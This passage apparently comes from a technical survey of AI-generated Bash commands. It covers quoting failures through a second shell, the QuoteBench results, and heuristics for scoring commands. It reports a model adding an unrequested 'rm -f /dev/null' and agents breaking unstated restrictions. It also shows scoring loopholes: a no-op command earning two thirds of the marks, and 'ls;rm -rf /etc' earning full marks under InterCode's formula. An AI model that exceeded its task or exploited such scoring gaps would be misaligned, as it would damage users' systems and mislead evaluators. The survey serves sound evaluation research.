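Missing knowledge is only part of the explanation. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) uses the term "knowing-doing gap" for cases in which a model describes the right procedure, even as working code, but then fails to carry it out. *SoK* (2026), a survey of secure code generation, similarly reports that models usually have the relevant security knowledge but lose much of it when writing working code. The survey found that they still applied the relevant principle correctly in most cases.

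In Bash, the gap might look like this. The request is to sort `names.txt` and keep the result in the same file.

```
sort names.txt > names.txt        # wrong
sort -o names.txt names.txt       # right
```

A model may write `sort file > file` even if it can correctly answer, when asked, that Bash empties the output file before `sort` opens it. Unlike a direct question, a request to sort a file doesn't bring up that rule, and `>` is by far the most familiar way to save output.

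*Evaluating Large Language Models’ Knowledge in Specific Domains* (Famà, 2025) measured the gap for Bash by testing nine models with 900 questions. The models averaged 89% on multiple-choice questions about what commands do, 71% on recognizing which of six commands served the same purpose as a given one, and 67% on writing scripts. The drop is only indicative, because the three tasks use different scales. Guessing would earn 25% on the multiple-choice questions, while the script-writing score is an average grade from another language model, not the share of scripts that were correct. The three OpenAI models did slightly better at writing scripts (85.5%) than at comparing commands (82.4%), although they too scored highest on the factual questions.

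### Surroundings the model cannot see

The same command can do the right thing on one machine but not on another. For example, a user might ask for a copy of the folder `photos` inside the folder `backup`.

```
cp -R photos/ backup                       # wrong on some machines
mkdir -p backup && cp -R photos backup     # right on Linux and macOS
```

If `backup` exists, the first command creates `backup/photos` on Linux, as the user wanted. On macOS, whose `cp` comes from BSD, the slash after `photos` makes `cp` copy the folder's contents, so the pictures go directly into `backup` with whatever is already there. If `backup` does not exist, both systems create it as a copy of `photos`. None of these cases produces an error message. To avoid the mistake, the model would need information about the operating system and whether the folder exists, or it would have to write a command that works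 regardless, as the second one does.

Whether a command works as intended can also depend on the tool's version and the operating system. According to *Turing Completeness of GNU find* (2026), the flag `-files0-from` needs GNU `find` 4.9.0 or later. *An Empirical Analysis of Cross-OS Portability Issues in Python Projects* (2026) found that shell commands inside Python programs rarely raised an error on a different system, and instead produced a wrong exit status or different output.

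Agents in particular can run a valid command in the wrong folder. Suppose an agent has to empty the folder `build`. It sends `cd build`, sees that the command succeeded, and then sends `rm -rf *`. If the software starts a new Bash process for each command, the `cd` has no effect on the second one, and `rm` deletes the contents of the parent folder instead. `find build -mindepth 1 -delete` avoids the problem because it names the folder in the same command. An agent can also run `pwd` to check the current folder before it deletes anything, whereas a model that has to answer in a single reply can only guess or ask.

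### Requests that leave something out

Some requests do not contain enough information to settle on one command. Say that each line of `orders.csv` holds an order number, a date in the form 2026-05-17 and a customer, with no header line. "Show me the last ten orders" could mean either of these:

```
tail -n 10 orders.csv                       # the last ten lines
sort -t, -k2,2 orders.csv | tail -n 10      # the ten latest dates
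```

Both readings are sensible, and they give the same result as long as the file is sorted by date. If someone has added an old order at the bottom, the results differ.

Models tend to pick one interpretation of a request without telling the user. *ClarEval* (2026), a test of whether coding agents ask for clarification, calls this a "silent failure" and found that it was the most common failure when the agent had a single turn. The agent assumes the most likely meaning, for instance that "clean up" a table always means deleting the rows with missing values. *NaSh* (2025), a design for a shell that takes requests in plain language, argues that the user is also less likely to notice the mistake, because they are further from the command's logic than someone who typed it.

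Missing restrictions may be worse than a vague goal, because agents still complete the task. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five models in four agent programs on 48 tasks, first with all the necessary information and then with the goal, context or restrictions unclear or missing, for 20,160 runs in all. When the goal was unclear, the share of completed tasks fell by 57 percentage points, partly because agents stopped to ask. When the restrictions were unclear, it fell by only 2 points, but the share of runs that kept to the restrictions fell by 73 points. Much of that drop reflects rules that nobody had told the agents, so it does not measure carelessness, but an agent may still have touched something off limits while finishing the task.

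### Additions nobody asked for

Sometimes a model fulfils the request and then goes on. The command mentioned earlier, which removed empty folders and then deleted `/dev/null`, is an example. Llama-3.1-8B wrote it for Westenfelder and colleagues:

```
find /system/temp -type d -empty -delete -print; rm -f /dev/null 2>&1     # wrong
find /system/temp -type d -empty -delete                                  # reference command
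```

The model's command completes the task with `-delete`. The `-print` that follows harmlessly lists each deleted folder. The semicolon starts a second command, which runs whether or not the first succeeded. `rm -f` deletes without prompting, and `2>&1` sends error messages to the same place as normal output.

`/dev/null` is a device that discards whatever is written to it. Normally only an administrator can delete it, but commands in a test container often run with administrator rights. If a command deletes the device, the next administrator command that ends in `> /dev/null` creates an ordinary file in its place. That file keeps what is written to it, and other users' programs may not be allowed to write to it.

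Nobody has traced where the addition came from. One guess is that the model combined two familiar endings. Scripts often finish by deleting a temporary file with `rm -f`, and they often silence a command with `> /dev/null 2>&1`. Both fragments are usually harmless, and the model's line contains most of each. Westenfelder and colleagues describe only this case, so their paper doesn't show how often such additions happen.

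The reference command can also do more than the user asked. If `/system/temp` contains only empty folders, `find` deletes them and then `/system/temp` itself. Adding `-mindepth 1` before the tests would prevent that.

### Do faulty training examples contribute?

Models trained on wrong commands may well repeat them. Westenfelder and colleagues checked 224 test items drawn from the NL2Bash corpus and found faults in about half. They warn that the rest of the corpus, which many researchers have used for training, may also contain a significant share of errors.

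Their own training set of 40,939 pairs has a related weakness. It was too large to check by hand, so they used a parser to discard commands that were not valid Bash. The parser catches syntax errors but not semantic ones, so some of the remaining training commands may not do what their descriptions say. KaliBench's results suggest how many errors a stricter check might find. A language model compared the machine-written commands with the documentation and removed about half, and running the rest exposed invented tools or invalid arguments in another 12%.

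It is still conjecture that faulty training examples cause models to write faulty commands. Testing this would require training the same model twice, with and without the bad pairs, which none of these studies did. Westenfelder and colleagues found that training on their pairs made their two largest open models less accurate, but they attribute this to the limits of their hardware. Any effect is probably strongest in small models trained specifically on such pairs. A general-purpose model learns Bash from much more text, including forum posts and scripts whose error rate nobody has measured.

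## Quoting errors and commands that pass through a second shell

A command can be right when the model writes it and wrong by the time it runs. This happens when the text passes through two shells, because each one expands it and removes quotes. A second shell usually comes in when the command has to run somewhere else. For example, `ssh` carries commands to another machine, and `docker exec` can start a shell inside a container, a sealed-off environment on the same machine. Software often builds the line by pasting the model's text between double quotes:

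```
bash -c "COMMAND"
ssh web1 "COMMAND"
```

The outer shell reads the whole line. The inner shell reads and runs only what the outer shell passes on.

### What each shell receives

The correct command for deleting old log files had its pattern in single quotes. Double quotes work just as well if Bash runs the command directly:

```
find /srv/logs -type f -name "*.log" -mtime +30 -delete
```

Pasted into `bash -c "..."`, the same text goes through these stages:

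```
outer shell reads:  bash -c "find /srv/logs -type f -name "*.log" -mtime +30 -delete"
inner shell reads:  find /srv/logs -type f -name *.log -mtime +30 -delete
find receives:      [/srv/logs] [-type] [f] [-name] [install.log] [-mtime] [+30] [-delete]
```

The outer shell treats the quote before `*.log` as the end of the quoted text and the quote after it as the start of a new quoted section. It removes all four quotes, so the pattern reaches the inner shell unquoted. If `install.log` is in the current folder, `find` deletes nothing and returns zero. This is the same silent error as in the table of ten commands, but here the model did not cause it.

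The version with single quotes would have survived, because single quotes are ordinary characters inside double quotes. But they don't protect a dollar sign there. This command prints the first word of each line:

```
model writes:       awk '{print $1}' access.log
outer shell reads:  bash -c "awk '{print $1}' access.log"
inner shell reads:  awk '{print }' access.log
```

The outer shell replaces `$1` with its own first argument, which is normally empty here, so `awk` prints every line in full and the exit status is again zero.

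The outer shell also removes some backslashes. Inside double quotes, according to GNU's *Double Quotes*, Bash removes a backslash only before a dollar sign, backquote, double quote, another backslash or line break. The `\;` at the end of `find ... -exec rm {} \;` therefore reaches the inner shell intact. But `sed 's/\$/USD/' prices.txt`, which replaces a dollar sign with "USD", becomes `sed 's/$/USD/' prices.txt`. In `sed`, a bare `$` means the end of a line, so the command adds "USD" to the end of every line instead.

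With `ssh`, the expansion may also happen on the wrong machine. The example in ShellCheck's *SC2029* is `ssh host "echo $HOSTNAME"`, which prints the name of the user's computer instead of the server's. Worse, if the variable `CACHE` exists only on the server, `ssh web1 "rm -r $CACHE/*"` sends the server the command `rm -r /*`.

`ssh` uses a second shell even if nobody types `bash -c`. The most common version of `ssh` joins its arguments with spaces and sends the result as one command, according to OpenBSD's *ssh* manual page. The user's shell on the server then runs that text with its `-c` option, according to the *sshd* page. Quotes that protected an argument on the first machine are gone by then. Colin Watson of the Debian project told the `ssh` developers that `ssh host cat 'path with spaces'` reaches the server as four words. The correct form is `ssh host "cat 'path with spaces'"`. The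 Wooledge wiki's *ssh eats my word boundaries!* calls this behavior a bug that `ssh` copied from an older program.

`bash -c` and `ssh` can damage the same command in different ways. Suppose the model writes `grep "disk full" app.log` and the software puts its own double quotes around it. The space between `disk` and `full` is now unprotected, so the outer shell splits the command there into two arguments, `grep disk` and `full app.log`. GNU's *Invoking Bash* specifies that `bash -c` takes only the first argument as the command and uses the next as a name for the shell, so it runs `grep disk`, which waits for input. `ssh` joins the two arguments again, so the server searches for the word "disk" in two files, `full` and `app.log`.

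### The QuoteBench tasks

Li and colleagues published QuoteBench in August 2026 to separate the errors a model makes from errors that arise after it has finished writing. They chose the tasks by studying 86 failures from their own sessions with coding agents and 17 from public bug reports, which they had selected from 412 candidates. The 56 tasks fall into 14 families of four. The families include writing a text file, renaming files in bulk, replacing text with `sed`, counting matches with `grep` and recording a change in Git, a program that tracks versions of files. Each family has one harmless control and three hostile variants, which involve the same operation on text or filenames full of quotes, dollar signs, line breaks or leading hyphens.

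The model gets one attempt at each task. Its command runs in a fresh folder with a 15-second limit, and a program then checks the files and other conditions that the command left behind. Any command that produces exactly the right final state passes. To test the checks, Li and colleagues damaged correct results in 197 ways, for instance by changing one byte or adding a stray file, and the checks rejected every one.

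One of the hostile tasks is to create a file `out.txt` with exactly these two lines, followed by a single line break:

```
back\slash and `date` here
'single' "double" $(pwd) 100%
```

The obvious attempt is to put the text between double quotes after `echo`:

```
echo "back\slash and `date` here
'single' "double" $(pwd) 100%" > out.txt
```

Bash runs `date` and `pwd` and inserts their output. It also takes the double quotes around the word "double" as its own and removes them. If the task runs in the folder `/work`, the file might contain this:

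```
back\slash and Sat Dec  5 09:30:00 UTC 2026 here
'single' double /work 100%
```

The exit status is zero. Single quotes avoid all three faults, but the text itself contains single quotes. The usual way round this is `'\''`, which closes the quoted text, adds a literal single quote and opens quoted text again:

```
printf '%s\n' 'back\slash and `date` here
'\''single'\'' "double" $(pwd) 100%' > out.txt
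```

Here `printf` prints the text exactly as it stands and adds the final line break. This command passes if Bash runs it directly.

If the software pastes the model's carefully quoted command into `bash -c "..."`, the outer shell runs `date` and `pwd` and strips the quotes around "double". The inner shell then writes the altered text, so the file has the same three faults as the one from the obvious attempt.

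A model that expects the second shell can put a backslash before each character that the outer shell would act on:

```
printf '%s\n' 'back\slash and \`date\` here
'\''single'\'' \"double\" \$(pwd) 100%' > out.txt
```

The outer shell removes the five new backslashes, and the inner shell receives the correct command. If there is no outer shell after all, the backslashes stay and end up in the file. Each version therefore works only on the path it was written for:

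| The command | Run directly | Run through a second shell |
|---|---|---|
| without the extra backslashes | correct file | date and folder inserted, double quotes missing |
| with the extra backslashes | five stray backslashes | correct file |

### The same replies on two paths

The main experiment has the same layout as that table. Li and colleagues gave each model two prompts that differed in one sentence, which said either that Bash would run the reply as it stands or that the software would insert it between double quotes in `bash -c "R"`. The second prompt gave no advice on quoting. They then ran every reply both ways. Because the text of a reply stays the same, any difference between its two runs must come from the second shell.

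They tested eight model configurations on July 31, 2026. In the table, "told" means the prompt mentioned the second shell, and the figures are percentages of the 56 tasks.

| Model | Not told, run directly | Not told, second shell | Told, second shell | Told, run directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 100.0 | 28.6 | 89.3 | 50.0 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 98.2 | 25.0 | 80.4 | 33.9 |
| Opus-5 | 96.4 | 30.4 | 89.3 | 42.9 |
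| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 96.4 | 28.6 | 58.9 | 67.9 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 94.6 | 30.4 | 91.1 | 55.4 |
| Opus-4.8 | 91.1 | 26.8 | 57.1 | 62.5 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 85.7 | 30.4 | 30.4 | 83.9 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 78.6 | 19.6 | 14.3 | 80.4 |

The six frontier configurations (the first six rows) passed 91.1% to 100% of the tasks when Bash ran their replies directly. Models of this class have nearly solved ordinary quoting, at least in tasks of this size. With the second shell, pass rates fell by 55.4 to 73.2 percentage points across all eight configurations, and by at least 64.3 for the frontier six. Of the 415 replies that worked directly, 292 failed when passed through the second shell. Even on the harmless controls, pass rates fell by 28.6 to 57.1 points, because models put double quotes and dollar signs into ordinary commands.

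When the prompt mentioned the second shell, the six frontier models recovered 30.4 to 60.7 points, Qwen3.5-27B gained nothing, and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite lost another 5.4 points. The frontier models' replies to this prompt did much worse when Bash ran them directly (right-hand column), which confirms that the models had rewritten their commands for the second shell.

For GPT-5.6-sol, the sum in percentage points is:

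```
-64.3 + 60.7 = -3.6
```

The model passed 53 tasks when Bash ran its replies directly. The same replies passed only 17 when they went through a second shell, which broke 36 working commands. When the prompt correctly described the second shell, the model wrote new replies that passed 51. An ordinary evaluation would miss the breakage because it would tell the model how its command will run, run it that way, and report only the 53 and the 51. If someone later added a second shell without changing the prompt, the score would probably be closer to 17 than to 51.

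The description also has to be exact. In a further test, Li and colleagues told GPT-5.6-sol that single quotes would surround its reply. The model passed 53 tasks when the software used single quotes and 10 when it used double quotes.

More reasoning did not make up for a prompt that left out the second shell. When the prompt mentioned that shell, Opus-4.8 passed 39.3% of the tasks run through it at the lowest reasoning setting and 94.6% at the highest. When the prompt did not mention it, the pass rate rose only from 28.6% to 30.4%, because nothing in the prompt indicated that the command needed backslashes for a second shell. Advice on how to escape special characters mainly helped models with mid-range pass rates. Sonnet-4.6 gained 25 points from it, while GPT-5.6-sol lost 8.9 and the two weakest models gained 1.8 each.

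The path can also change which model scores higher. Gemini-3.5-Flash beat GPT-5.6-sol by one task when Bash ran the replies directly, but trailed it by 18 when the prompt mentioned the second shell. Four other pairs of models changed places, but each of those reversals involved a one-task lead on one of the paths and could easily be chance.

Several checks support the main result. A real `ssh` connection produced the same loss as the simulated second shell for seven configurations and differed by one task for the eighth. Collecting two more replies per task and prompt gave similar results. To rule out that the models had seen the published tasks in training, Li and colleagues wrote 42 unpublished hostile tasks for GPT-5.6-sol and Opus-4.8. Both models passed 92.9% of these when their commands ran directly, but their pass rates fell by more than 70 points when the commands went through the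 second shell.

These figures don't estimate how often commands fail in everyday use. The researchers constructed the tasks, and three quarters of them contain text chosen to cause trouble. QuoteBench tests one mechanism and allows one attempt, whereas an agent could often read the error message and try again. It covers only Bash, not the Windows shells. No one knows how many agent commands pass through an extra shell that the prompt doesn't mention. Five of the 17 public incidents involved a second shell, but people report only commands that fail.

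### Failures that return zero

An agent that judges its work by exit status would have missed many of the failures in QuoteBench. The range given earlier, 23.4% to 47.0% of failing runs, comes from a separate experiment in which no command went through a second shell. Li and colleagues asked six models for either a plain command or a call to a shell tool, in which the command fills a labeled field. They ran every command once with the Linux utilities and once with the macOS utilities, giving four groups of 4,368 runs.

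| Utilities | Form of the reply | Failed runs | Of these, exit status zero | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| macOS | plain command | 138 | 48 | 34.8% |
| macOS | tool call | 132 | 62 | 47.0% |
| Linux | plain command | 116 | 41 | 35.3% |
| Linux | tool call | 222 | 52 | 23.4% |

The number of silent errors varies little between groups, from 41 to 62, so their share of failures varies mostly because the number of visible failures does. Across the four groups, a third of the failures were silent, or about 1.2% of all runs. In every group, silent errors outnumbered what Li and colleagues class as syntax errors, although that class also includes commands that misused a utility.

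These figures don't show how many of the failures behind a second shell are silent. The `find`, `awk` and `out.txt` examples all return zero, but others produce an error. If the model writes `echo 'a 6" pipe'`, the inch mark ends the surrounding double quotes early, the last single quote is unmatched, and the outer shell rejects the whole line. Reading the command beforehand doesn't help much, and ShellCheck misses most of these failures, because the text is correct as it stands.

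### Escaping and temporary scripts

Two simple repairs remove the problem if they come at the point where the software inserts the model's text. One is to escape the text. A method that works in any common shell, which ShellCheck's *SC3050* recommends, is to replace every single quote in the text with `'\''` and then put single quotes around the whole. They take the place of the double quotes:

```
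bash -c 'awk '\''{print $1}'\'' access.log'
```

The outer shell now removes only the quotes and passes the model's exact command to the inner shell. In Bash, `printf %q` escapes text automatically, but according to the Wooledge wiki, other shells may not be able to read the result. The software must escape the text once for each extra shell. A program that starts `ssh` itself and passes the whole reply as a single argument needs no escaping, because no outer shell reads the line.

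The other fix is to save the reply in a temporary file and run `bash reply.sh`. The outer shell then parses only that short command, and the inner shell reads the reply's commands from the file. Microsoft's AutoGen, one of the six agent programs that Li and colleagues examined, already works this way. The software has to create the file and delete it afterwards, and for a remote command it must first copy the file to the other machine.

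Sending the commands to the remote shell as input avoids the copying:

```
ssh web1 bash << "EOF"
awk '{print $1}' access.log
EOF
```

This form is a heredoc, which passes the lines up to the closing marker to a program as its standard input. The remote command therefore can't use standard input for anything else, according to the Wooledge wiki. The quotes around the first `EOF` are needed to stop the local shell from expanding the variables before it sends the text (ShellCheck *SC2087*). An unquoted heredoc can spoil a temporary script in the same way if the software uses one to write the file.

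In Li and colleagues' tests, escaping and temporary scripts each fixed all 292 commands that the second shell had broken. Neither fixed any of the 33 commands that had failed when Bash ran them directly, because both methods pass the model's text to Bash unchanged, including errors such as an invented flag or a missing `+`.

Both repairs also require control over how the command is inserted. A remote service or an automated build system may wrap the command where the caller can't change it. When an agent writes `ssh web1 "..."` itself, the surrounding software receives one finished line and can't determine whether a `$HOSTNAME` in it should refer to the local machine or the server. In such cases the agent has to get the quoting right for both shells, and the best available help, at least for the stronger models, is a prompt that describes exactly which shells the command will pass through.

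Another approach is to give the agent separate tools for common jobs, so that text is passed as data and never becomes part of a command. The results of *QuoteBench* and *Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (2026), a study of agents that operate phones, differ on this approach. In one task of the phone study, an agent limited to Bash could not read a database's layout because of errors with nested quotes and heredocs, and it wrote empty markers into fields that should have held something else. With a tool for database queries, it finished correctly in two calls. In another task, handling a single apostrophe in a note took the agent ten steps in Bash, but only one call with a tool for writing files. These two pairs of runs were picked as illustrations, but both patterns recurred in a second agent program.

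Li and colleagues tried structured operations on 18 tasks with two models and got 25 correct results out of 36, compared with 35 for plain Bash. Most of the failures occurred because the models copied the markers that enclosed the text in the instructions into the text itself, an error unrelated to the shell. The trial was small, but it suggests that a tool removes the quoting problem only if the model gives it exactly the right text. The software must also pass that text on correctly. When the researchers pasted replies into JSON, a common format for tool calls, without escaping them, success fell by 51.8 to 66.1 percentage points, about as much as when replies passed through a second shell. Success did not fall when the replies were escaped correctly.

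## Scoring generated commands

Li and colleagues could score QuoteBench by comparing files byte for byte, because each of its tasks has exactly one right result. Most requests leave more room. Vo, Paulovicks and Sheinin (2024), in *Execution-Based Evaluation of Natural Language to Bash and PowerShell for Incident Remediation*, list five correct commands for creating a file of 512 kilobytes. Each relies on a different utility, and two of them look like this:

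```
truncate -s 512k data.dat
head -c 512K /dev/zero > data.dat
```

Scoring thousands of commands requires an automatic test of whether two commands do the same job, but no such test can be right every time. Agarwal, Chakraborti and colleagues (2021) point out in *NeurIPS 2020 NLC2CMD Competition* that the question is undecidable because Bash is a full programming language. For example, if a program `p` prints nothing and changes nothing, `p; echo done` does the same job as `echo done` only if `p` eventually stops. A test that handled every such pair correctly could therefore determine whether any given program stops, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936. Everyday commands rarely raise this problem, but scorers still have to use an equivalence heuristic, an automatic test that is sometimes wrong.

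Westenfelder and colleagues describe the task in a compact notation:

- `t` is the request, `b` the reference command and `b'` the model's command.
- `e` is the environment, meaning the machine with its files and settings.
- `g(b, e) = o` means that running `b` in `e` produces the outcome `o`, which includes both the printed text and the state of the system afterwards. Running `b'` produces `o'`.
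- `m(t, o, o')` is the ideal test. It equals 1 if the two outcomes amount to the same thing for this request, and 0 if they don't.

The request appears in `m` because it determines which differences matter. For the earlier disk-usage request, a plain number and a rounded figure with a unit are equally good. If the user had wanted a number for a calculation, only the plain number would work.

Scores based on running commands also depend on the environment. If a folder contains only `.txt` files, a command that deletes everything and one that deletes only the `.txt` files both leave it empty. Agarwal and colleagues warn that running commands therefore tends to overestimate accuracy. They mention a remedy from SQL research, which is to run each pair of commands in several environments.

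### Comparing the text

The heuristics that need the least compute compare commands without running them. BLEU, a measure from machine translation, counts the short runs of words two commands share. Tf-idf compares their vocabulary and gives more weight to rare words. Both can be badly misleading. In the earlier table of ten commands, the faulty one with `-mtime 30` differs from the correct one by a single character, while the equally correct version ending in `-exec rm {} \;` looks much less like it.

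A command can mislead a human reader in the same way. Vo and colleagues asked a model to list the `.dat` files in ascending order of size, and it wrote `ls -lh *.dat | sort -k5`. The `-h` flag prints sizes with unit suffixes, such as `1.1K`, and `sort` compares them as text, so a file of 900 bytes comes after one of 1.1 kilobytes.

The organizers of the NLC2CMD competition designed a score specifically for Bash. It ignores arguments such as filenames, on the grounds that users can fill those in themselves, and compares utilities and flags. For each position in a pipeline, the calculation is:

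```
flag score    = (2 × shared flags − all distinct flags) / flags in the longer list
utility score = (1 + flag score) / 2    if the utilities match
utility score = −1                      if they differ
```

Each command's score was the average over the pipeline multiplied by the system's stated confidence. A system could offer up to five commands per request, and if any scored above zero, the highest score counted.

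The table applies the formula to four pairs at full confidence. The first three come from Hugging Face's *NL2SH ALFA* page, which contains test data from Westenfelder and colleagues, who wrote two acceptable commands for each request. The last comes from the earlier table.

| One command | The other command | Same job? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| `ls` | `ls -l` | yes | 0 |
| `rm does_not_exist.txt` | `unlink does_not_exist.txt` | yes | −1 |
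| `find . -size +100M` | `find . -size +100M -print` | yes | 0.5 |
| `find /srv/logs -type f -name '*.log' -mtime +30 -delete` | `find /srv/logs -delete -type f -name '*.log' -mtime +30` | no | 1 |

The last command deletes the whole folder but still gets full marks because the formula doesn't include the order of flags. It doesn't include arguments either, so five of the nine faulty commands in that table get full marks, including the one with `-mtime 30` and the one that leaves out the folder.

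In practice, the score more often makes the opposite mistake of rejecting commands that are equivalent. Westenfelder and colleagues tested it with a threshold of 0.75 for equivalence, and it recognized only 20% of the equivalent pairs. It penalizes a different utility so heavily that a pair like `rm` and `unlink` cannot reach the threshold. One extra flag is often enough to put a pair below it too. If the shorter command has *n* flags and the longer one has the same flags plus one more, the score is *n*/(*n* + 1), which reaches 0.75 only when *n* is at least 3. Most of the short commands in the test data have fewer than three flags.

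Fu and colleagues, whose team won the competition, acknowledge that an ideal measure would check whether both commands produce the same result. The organizers also knew this, but they chose the simpler score partly because they were still collecting test requests during the competition and had no time to build an environment for each one.

### Twelve heuristics and 600 pairs

Westenfelder and colleagues compared twelve heuristics on the same data. Each of their 300 requests had two acceptable commands, which formed the 300 equivalent pairs. To make 300 non-equivalent pairs, they shifted the column of second commands by ten rows, so that each first command was paired with a command for a different request. For example, `ls` was paired with `id -un`, which prints the user's name.

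They report precision, the share of accepted pairs that are equivalent, and recall, the share of equivalent pairs that the heuristic accepts. F1 combines the two into one number that is high only if both are high. The table shows eight of the twelve heuristics.

| Heuristic | Commands run? | Precision | Recall | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLC2CMD score | no | 0.98 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
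| BLEU | no | 0.99 | 0.39 | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| tf-idf | no | 0.99 | 0.46 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| GPT-4 as judge | no | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| embedding | no | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| tf-idf on the output | yes | 0.99 | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| embedding of the output | yes | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| GPT-4 as judge, with the output | yes | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Comparing commands by their embeddings from the mxbai model matches many equivalent commands that share few words, but it also matched about 50 of the 300 unrelated pairs. Comparing embeddings of the commands' output instead reduced that to about 8.

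Running the commands helped the GPT-4 judge more than it helped the embedding. From the text alone it accepted 153 of the equivalent pairs, and with the output in front of it 273. In counts, its final result looks roughly like this:

| | Judged equivalent | Judged different |
|---|---|---|
| 300 equivalent pairs | 273 | 27 |
| 300 non-equivalent pairs | 3 | 297 |

The first row follows from the recall, since 0.91 × 300 = 273. A precision of 0.99 means that these 273 were 99% of the pairs the judge accepted, so it accepted about 276 pairs, of which 3 were wrong.

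Such a judge errs on the strict side. Suppose a model writes 240 correct commands and 60 wrong ones. At these rates, the judge would accept about 218 of the correct ones and perhaps one of the wrong ones, so the model's published score would be 73% instead of 80%.

Scoring accuracy depends heavily on the quality of the judge model. When shown the command output, GPT-3.5 reached an F1 of only 0.75 and Llama-3.1-8B reached 0.80, both below the embedding method, which takes much less compute.

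### Judges that do not run the code

Scoring commands by running them takes work, since somebody has to prepare an environment for every request. A model that could tell whether two commands are equivalent by reading them would avoid that work. In the test above, GPT-4 failed to recognize almost half of the equivalent pairs, but that model dates from 2023.

In more recent work on other programming languages, *Evaluating Language Models on Cross-Language Code Functional Equivalence* (Sun, Uchôa and colleagues, 2026) tested whether nine models could tell if pairs of programs in C++, Java and Python were equivalent. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 97% of the time on short artificial programs. On programs that people had written independently in the same language, its accuracy ranged from 80% to 93%, depending on the language and on whether the pair was equivalent. It also gave different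 answers when asked the same question again, and was more likely to call non-equivalent programs equivalent on harder problems.

Some weaker models called nearly every pair equivalent. Mistral-7B was right on practically all the equivalent pairs but only 2% to 3% of the others. On a test with equal numbers of both, this gives an accuracy of about 50%, the same as guessing. Llama-3.1-8B accepted 98% of equivalent pairs and at least 93% of the rest. But when Westenfelder and colleagues asked the same model to compare Bash commands by reading them, it accepted only 5% of the equivalent pairs. Its answers seem to have depended more on the set-up of the test than on the code.

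The best models of late 2026 are well ahead of o4-mini and would probably make better judges, but neither study measured how much better they are at comparing Bash commands.

A judge can also score a command without a reference command, which live requests don't have. Vo, Paulovicks and Sheinin (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge for Reference-less Automatic Code Validation and Refinement*, had a model list what the request requires, describe what the command does, and compare the two in both directions, which should reveal unrequested additions as well as omissions. They tested the method on 150 tasks and found it up to 8% better than an earlier judge, using execution results as the standard. The method still depends on the model describing the command correctly, and a model that misunderstands `-mtime 30` when writing a command may misunderstand it again when reading one.

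### Realistic mistakes

Jacobs and colleagues object that the non-equivalent pairs in the 600-pair test were too easy to tell apart. When a model asked to list files makes a mistake, it lists the wrong files or leaves some out rather than printing the user's name, so its output looks much like the correct output.

The problem emerged during the search for the best threshold, the similarity above which two outputs count as the same. On the original pairs, lower thresholds gave better results. A lower threshold would normally let more wrong commands through, but here it rarely did because the wrong commands had so little in common with the right ones. A stronger embedding model, Qwen3-Embedding-8B, brought no clear benefit.

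So they wrote realistic mistakes for each task by hand, such as deleting every file in a folder instead of only the text files, or counting the words in the wrong file. F1 fell for both embedding models, and the best thresholds rose to 0.92 for mxbai and 0.849 for Qwen3. Westenfelder and colleagues had used 0.75 with mxbai. Jacobs and colleagues suspect this was too low, which would make models look better than they are by accepting commands that nearly work.

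The older scoring method reached an F1 of 0.735 with the realistic mistakes. Jacobs and colleagues raised this to 0.798 by using Qwen3, a higher threshold and a new scoring formula. Neither figure is impressive, because a heuristic that accepted every command would get 0.67 on a set with equal numbers of right and wrong commands.

They did not repeat the test with a language model as judge because their main experiment involved 198,000 attempts and a judge would have cost too much. GPT-4's 95% accuracy with command output was therefore measured only on the easy pairs. Its accuracy may fall less than that of the embeddings on harder pairs, because a judge given the request can detect that a word count belongs to the wrong file, but nobody has tested this.

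Some of the equivalent pairs are also too easy. In 21 of the first 100 on the Hugging Face page, the two commands are identical, so any text comparison gets them right.

### Scoring the final state

A comparison of printed output does not help with a command like `rm` or `chmod`, which normally prints nothing. For such commands the scorer has to look at the final state instead. Yang, Prabhakar and colleagues (2023), in *InterCode*, built a widely used test on this idea from commands in the NL2Bash corpus. It runs the model's command and the reference command in identical containers, uses Git to list the files that each one added, changed or deleted, and combines three parts into a score between 0 and 1:

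```
score = 0.34 × similarity of the printed output
      + 0.33 × (1 − erf(missed changes + extra changes))
      + 0.33 × share of the common changes with the right content
```

Here `erf` is the Gauss error function, which starts at 0 and rises quickly towards 1. If the two commands have no changes in common, the third part receives full credit.

That rule gives a surprising result for requests that only ask for information. Suppose the request is to count the files in a folder, and the model answers with `true`, a command that does nothing. The output is wrong, but there are no missed or extra changes:

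```
0.34 × 0  +  0.33 × 1  +  0.33 × 1  =  0.66
```

A model that does nothing still gets two thirds of the marks. This can distort average scores and the training of any model that uses the score as a reward, which is one of the uses Yang and colleagues had in mind. It doesn't affect the success rate they report, because that counts only scores of exactly 1.

A correct command can also fail because the weights are fixed. For the request to create the folder `/testbed/test_dir`, the test data include two correct answers: `mkdir /testbed/test_dir` and the same command with `-v`, which prints a confirmation line. If the reference prints nothing, the command with `-v` loses the whole first part of the score because of that extra line. It gets 0.66, which counts as a failure.

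A more serious problem concerns where the software looks for changes. Yang and colleagues write that they monitor the entire container, but according to Jacobs and colleagues, Git recorded changes only in certain test folders. They give the example `ls;rm -rf /etc` as an answer to a request to list files. The first half prints the right list. The second half deletes the folder with most of the system's settings, which lies outside the area that Git watches:

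```
0.34 × 1  +  0.33 × 1  +  0.33 × 1  =  1
```

A command can get full marks even if it damages the machine outside the test folders. Git also misses some changes inside those folders. For example, it does not record empty folders, so it cannot show whether `mkdir` worked.

Vo and colleagues instead wrote separate checks for each task. A command fails if it makes any unexpected change to the files or produces any unexpected error message. This suits tasks with many right answers, but the checks' accuracy depends on how well their author anticipated those answers. The checks rejected a command that computed the date 90 days from now and stored it in a variable, and another that numbered the lines of a file but saved the result in a new file. Vo and colleagues think both should have passed. That is debatable, since the first shows the user nothing and the second creates a file the user didn't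 request.

### Wider monitoring and a formula for each type of task

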